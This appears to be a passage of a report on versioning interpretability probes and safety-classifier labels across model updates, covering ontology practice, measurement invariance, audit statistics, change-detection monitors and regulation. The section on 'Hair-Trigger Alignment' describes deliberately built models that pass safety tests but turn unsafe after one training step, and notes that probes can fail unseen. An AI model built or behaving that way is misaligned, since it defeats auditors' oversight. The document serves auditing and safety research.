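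SNOMED CT, a large terminology for health records, follows these rules. According to SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, a code must never change its meaning. Editors who retire a concept must choose a reason, and SNOMED International's *Changes to Components* lists which links to other concepts go with each reason. A duplicate gets exactly one "same as" link. An ambiguous concept gets a "possibly equivalent to" link for each useful meaning. If nobody can work out what a concept meant, it gets no link.

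The Gene Ontology, which biologists use to describe what genes do, shares a rule for changed definitions with other OBO Foundry vocabularies. *Stability of Term Meaning (principle 19)* says that editors must create a new term if a new definition would substantially change what the term refers to. They may correct grammar or clarify wording without creating a new term. If researchers discover 2,000 more proteins that fit the definition of "phosphoprotein", the term stays the same because it always referred to proteins of that kind.

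A retired term can point either to a replacement that software can make automatically or to candidates that a person should evaluate, according to the documentation of INCATools, a set of software tools for such vocabularies. For instance, the Gene Ontology retired GO:0000005, "ribosomal chaperone activity", because it mixed up a class of gene products with a biological process. Its entry still contains the old definition, the reason for its retirement and the identifiers of three other terms.

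Meta's Llama Guard models, which output codes for violations, show what can happen without such rules. In Llama Guard 2, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, S5 meant specialized advice and S9 meant hate. For Llama Guard 3, Meta inserted defamation as S5 and moved specialized advice and every category after it down one place, so S9 became indiscriminate weapons. Seven of the eleven old codes changed meaning.

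Suppose a company counts S9 flags every month to track hate speech. After the upgrade, its count would probably fall sharply even if users wrote as much hate speech as before. Meta could have avoided this by keeping the old codes and adding defamation and elections at the end. The damage is limited because the full category names appear in the prompt and customers can write their own list. Llama Guard 4 also kept Llama Guard 3's codes, according to Meta's documentation. But anyone who stored only the codes needs to know which release produced each one.

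### New version or new identifier?

In a concept vocabulary, a probe or feature applies the label, whereas in medicine a person reads the definition and applies the code. The probe or feature can start applying the label incorrectly even if the definition hasn't changed. A record therefore needs a permanent identifier for the definition and a version number for the tool that detects or produces the concept.

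| What happens | New version? | New identifier? |
|---|---|---|
| An editor corrects a spelling mistake in the definition | No | No |
| Engineers reset the threshold, or refit or realign the probe | Yes | No |
| The developer quantizes, fine-tunes or replaces the model | Yes, even if the probe stays frozen | No |
| Engineers find 2,000 more prompts that fit the definition | Only if they retrain or retest the probe | No |
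| The company decides that questions about lethal doses now count as harmful | Yes | Yes |
| People find that "deceptive" covers both an intention and an effect | Yes | Yes, one for each meaning |
| A "legal contracts" feature turns out to respond mainly to recipes | Yes | No, but the feature moves to a concept for recipes |

Small changes to a definition are harder to classify. Fodor and Lepore's standard, that expressions with the same meaning apply to exactly the same things, would require a new identifier if the change moved even one prompt into or out of the concept. OBO Foundry asks only for stability "within reason" and leaves the decision to editors. To make that decision less arbitrary, a company could have graders relabel the anchor prompts under the new wording. If they change no more labels than they do when they regrade under the old wording, the company can keep the identifier.

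Some taught words need stricter treatment. For example, Hewitt and colleagues defined one word by a Gemini model's probabilities, so that word needs a new identifier whenever Google replaces the model.

The next table shows a hypothetical record, continuing the example of the chatbot company whose update turned every score s into 1.2s + 0.5.

| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | C-48213 | C-48213 |
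| Name | Harmful request | Harmful request |
| Definition | A request for help to injure people, damage property or commit fraud; questions about doses of medicine don't count | Unchanged |
| Anchor set | 5,000 harmless, 1,000 harmful and 400 rude but harmless prompts, labelled by three people | Unchanged |
| Anchor-set hash | 7c1e…90ab | 7c1e…90ab |
| Checkpoint hash | 3fa9…c27d | b80e…41f6 |
| Probe-weights hash | d512…07ee | d512…07ee |
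| Layer and tokens read | Layer 16, average over the prompt | Unchanged |
| Input format | Chat template, no system text | Unchanged |
| Threshold | 2.33 | 3.30 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 52 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 748 of 1,000 | 747 of 1,000 |
| Rude prompts flagged | 4 of 400 | 4 of 400 |
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Status | Retired: model updated | Active |
| Successor | Version 2 | None |

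A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. In practice, changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so an auditor can confirm that the company used the recorded prompts and weights. The company can also publish the hash without revealing the prompts.

Version names and settings are not enough to identify a model. In most of the public updates that Shire and Kim examined, seven basic settings in the configuration file, including width, number of layers and vocabulary size, stayed the same. The hash of the weights would have changed with every update. The company should also keep the score of every anchor prompt, because it may lose access to the old checkpoint.

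If the company later decides that questions about lethal doses are harmful, it should retire C-48213 and create a new identifier. The link between the two should mark the new concept as a possible replacement, not an automatic one. An auditor can't tell from the old probe's logs how many dangerous dose questions users asked, much as no one can tell from the 1980 records who had hepatitis C.

### Anchor items and measurement invariance

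A version record lets people compare old and new scores, but they still have to decide whether the scores mean the same thing. Educational testing has a well-developed method for this. Suppose this year's students score five points higher on a new edition of an exam than last year's students did on the old one. They may know more, or the new exam may be easier. Test designers therefore put some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both editions. If both groups do equally well on the anchor items, the rest of the new exam is probably easier.

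A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability).

Researchers often check this with a linear model, score = a + b × ability + error, which they fit separately to each group. If b is the same in both groups, a given difference in ability produces the same difference in scores. If a is the same too, equal abilities produce equal average scores. Strict invariance also requires the errors to have the same spread.

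For a probe, the groups are the two model versions, and "ability" is how harmful a prompt is. AUROC can stay the same when a and b change a lot, but a fixed threshold is reliable only if a, b and the spread all stay the same. In the invented record, the update changed all three, so the company had to move the threshold even though the probe ranked prompts exactly as before.

Test designers also look for individual questions that have changed, for instance because someone leaked the answer. They call such a change item parameter drift. Engineers can check prompts the same way by fitting a line that predicts each new score from the old one. In the example, a question about locksmithing that used to score 0.4 should now score 1.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.98. If it scores 2.9 while most prompts lie within 0.2 of the line, something has changed for that specific prompt. Ten such prompts on one subject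 would stand out from the line, although they would hardly affect a correlation over the whole set.

In exams, anchor items can't always show whether the students or the questions have changed. If every anchor becomes easier by the same amount, the results look just as they would if the students had improved. This is less of a problem with a probe for harmful text, because the prompts are identical and their harmfulness depends only on the definition, so any general shift in the scores must come from the model. With a probe for flattery, the scores may also shift because the new model flatters more. The company therefore has to have people grade the new model's answers before it can say whether the probe or the behaviour has changed.

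### What a test result supports

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 fresh harmless prompts through the updated model, and the probe flags 10. The observed rate is 1%, but another 1,000 prompts might have produced 6 flags or 15. A common way to calculate the range of true rates that fit the result is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where n is the number of prompts, p is the share flagged, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

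| Flags | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 in 500 | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 50 in 5,000 | 0.8% to 1.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02% to 0.6% |

With 500 prompts, the auditor can't rule out that the false-positive rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. The auditor can barely rule this out with 1,000 prompts, but can do so easily with 5,000. Stricter targets need more prompts. A single flag in 1,000 prompts is consistent with a target of 0.1%, but also with a rate more than five times as high.

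The company's original figure was no more certain. Its engineers chose the threshold so that exactly 10 of 1,000 stored prompts triggered an alarm, but the true rate on new prompts could lie within roughly the same range. If an auditor finds a rate of 1.6% after an update, the true rate might not have changed.

Running the same prompts through both versions makes it easier to detect a change. Suppose flags rise from 10 to 20 in 1,000 prompts. If the auditor used different prompts for each version, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. If the prompts were the same, and 12 became flagged while 2 stopped being flagged, the comparison depends only on those 14 prompts. With no real change, each of them would be equally likely to gain or lose a flag, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3% of the time.

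Most audits are weak on small categories. If a probe catches all 50 test prompts about biological weapons, it could still be missing about 6% of such requests. The intervals also account only for chance in which prompts the auditor drew from a given source. They don't cover other kinds of prompts, which can have a very different false-positive rate, as Alpman and Altun found.

The auditor could reasonably write that version 2 of the probe, on the checkpoint with hash b80e…41f6, flags between 0.8% and 1.3% of harmless prompts like those sampled from the company's traffic in May. If the auditor also tested near misses, the report could add that the probe rarely flags rude prompts. To claim that "the model's concept of harm is unchanged", the auditor would also need evidence about the concept's effects and about kinds of prompt that the test left out.

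### What tests of outputs cannot guarantee

Many outside auditors have only black-box access to a model, meaning they can only send it prompts and read its answers. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., ICML 2026) proves that black-box tests can't guarantee that a model will stay aligned after its next update.

Their definitions are narrow and start with a list of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer the model should never give to it. A model is aligned if it produces none of these pairs. It is robust to a particular set of training data if it also produces none after one training step of any size on that data. They show that for any list and any training data, under mild technical conditions, an aligned model need not be robust. No black-box test can tell whether it is robust, even with unlimited questions.

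The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce the same outputs. Suppose two layers multiply their input by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂. Replacing these matrices with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix, leaves every output the same because A and A⁻¹ cancel, but it changes how the model responds to training.

Two versions of a model can give the same output and still respond differently to the same training step. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, which are 1 and 1 in one version and 10 and 0.1 in the other. Both versions turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. One training step of size 0.1 towards a target of 0.9, with half the squared error as the loss, changes both of the first version's weights to 0.99 and lowers its output to 0.98. In the second version, the same step reduces the weight of 0.1 to 0, so the output also falls to 0. Bakman and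 colleagues choose A so that the step makes a much larger network give a forbidden answer.

They also trained fragile versions of two real chat models, rewarding safe answers before a training step on 32 ordinary examples and unsafe answers after it. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the fragile version of Llama 3.2 3B gave safe answers 95% of the time before the step and 9% afterwards, while the ordinary model stayed at 97%. The method worked less reliably with other data. The fragile model gave safe answers 22% of the time after a step on examples from Dolly, another collection of instructions, and 92% of the time after a step on maths problems. With steps a tenth as large, the method failed to produce a model that was safe before the step and unsafe after it.

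The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. Somebody had to build these deliberately, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces them. The result concerns tests that an auditor runs before an update, so it isn't a reason to skip testing afterwards. It means that a clean report on one version can't guarantee that the next version would pass too.

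Because of the same cancellation, multiplying W₁ by A leaves every output unchanged but alters the activations between the two layers. A concept probe that reads those activations could stop working completely, and no test of the model's answers would reveal it.

### Noticing changes nobody announced

Auditors need to know that a model has changed before they can retest it, and providers don't always tell them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 commercial access points to language models, from 10 providers, for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers said they could not share details.

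Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitor that needs only ordinary access. It sends 800 short requests, based on a fixed set of prompts, and turns each answer into a vector. It then compares the new answers to each prompt with the old ones by calculating

2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where X and X′ are old answers, Y and Y′ are new ones, and E is the average over pairs. The result is about zero if the old and new answers differ from each other no more than they differ among themselves. To judge how large a value chance could produce, the monitor shuffles the old and new answers together many times and repeats the calculation.

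A monitor that runs every hour makes about 720 comparisons in a month, so at the usual 5% significance level it would raise about 36 false alarms. Leshin and colleagues therefore use a method designed for repeated testing, which adds up the evidence over successive comparisons. In trials on self-hosted models, the monitor detected a change of model family, model version, serving software or quantization at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

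Moonshot's own version of its Kimi K2 model appeared completely stable in November 2025, while nearly every check of the same model at another provider, DeepInfra, signalled a change. A third provider, Parasail, confirmed that one alarm had followed a hardware switch after a machine failed, so an alarm does not necessarily mean new weights. Servers can also vary constantly, which makes it hard to distinguish a change from ordinary instability.

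Other methods are meant to use fewer requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with any of several tokens, so even a slight change in the weights can change which token is most likely (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). The auditor may have to find new prompts after each change.

An alarm from any of these monitors is a reason to rerun the tests for each label, but it doesn't show which labels have gone wrong. Some labels may be wrong even without an alarm, because a probe can fail while the outputs stay the same.

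### Laws and company rules on model changes

The EU AI Act calls a change to an AI system a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a company that substantially modifies another company's system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider.

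Most of these rules are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment postponed the deadline for most high-risk uses to December 2, 2027. The European Commission published draft guidance in May 2026, but it covers only which systems count as high-risk, and guidance on the duties themselves is still to come (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes, as a rule of thumb, the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, that would mean training on roughly 5 trillion more. Shire and Kim found that even a very short fine-tuning run can make a probe's threshold unreliable, so the Commission's test is a poor guide to whether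 a probe still works, though it may be a sensible way to divide legal duties.

US rules for medical devices offer a closer model. Under guidance the Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with an AI-based device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

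Rules for frontier developers are newer. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. It also describes safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough.

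None of these rules appears to specifically require developers to retest a probe, steering vector or feature label after a model update, but some could do so indirectly. The EU Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight, so a new assessment might well include a probe that this oversight depends on. A medical device's change plan could list a probe's error rates among its tests, and a safety case that relied on a probe would be weak without up-to-date results.

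### Should retesting be compulsory?

The argument for a requirement is that these failures are common enough to matter and easy to miss, as Shire and Kim's tests of chat-model upgrades suggest. Researchers already recommend retesting. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study that advises checking a probe's error rates after every update, and Das and Fioretto, who advise retraining probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after model updates. Shire and Kim also describe how, in computer security, Berlin recalibrates a detector at each release to keep the false-positive rate at each threshold the same.

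Much of the work takes little compute, because one run of 6,400 stored prompts through a new model provides the activations for every probe in a vocabulary. Human review takes longer. If a company had 300 labels and people examined 200 near misses for each, at 30 seconds apiece, the work would take 500 hours per update. If companies had to do this after every small change, they would probably update less often or keep fewer labels.

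That second effect is a serious objection to the rule. A company with no probes would have nothing to retest, so the rule would burden only companies that had tried to monitor their models' internals. It could also delay urgent security fixes. And a pass might reassure people too much, because a probe that had detected the topic instead of the behaviour from the start would pass every time.

A narrower rule seems better. It would apply only to labels that a company relies on in a safety case, an audit or a public claim, and it would let the company choose how to fix a label that failed. As in the medical-device model, the company would state its tests and limits before the update. For instance, it might require the probe to flag between 0.5% and 2% of at least 5,000 harmless prompts and catch a stated share of the harmful ones in each category. If a label failed, the company could keep the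 old model in service, repair the tool or withdraw the claim. For an urgent fix, it could release the new model first and mark the label "untested" in the version record until the results came in.
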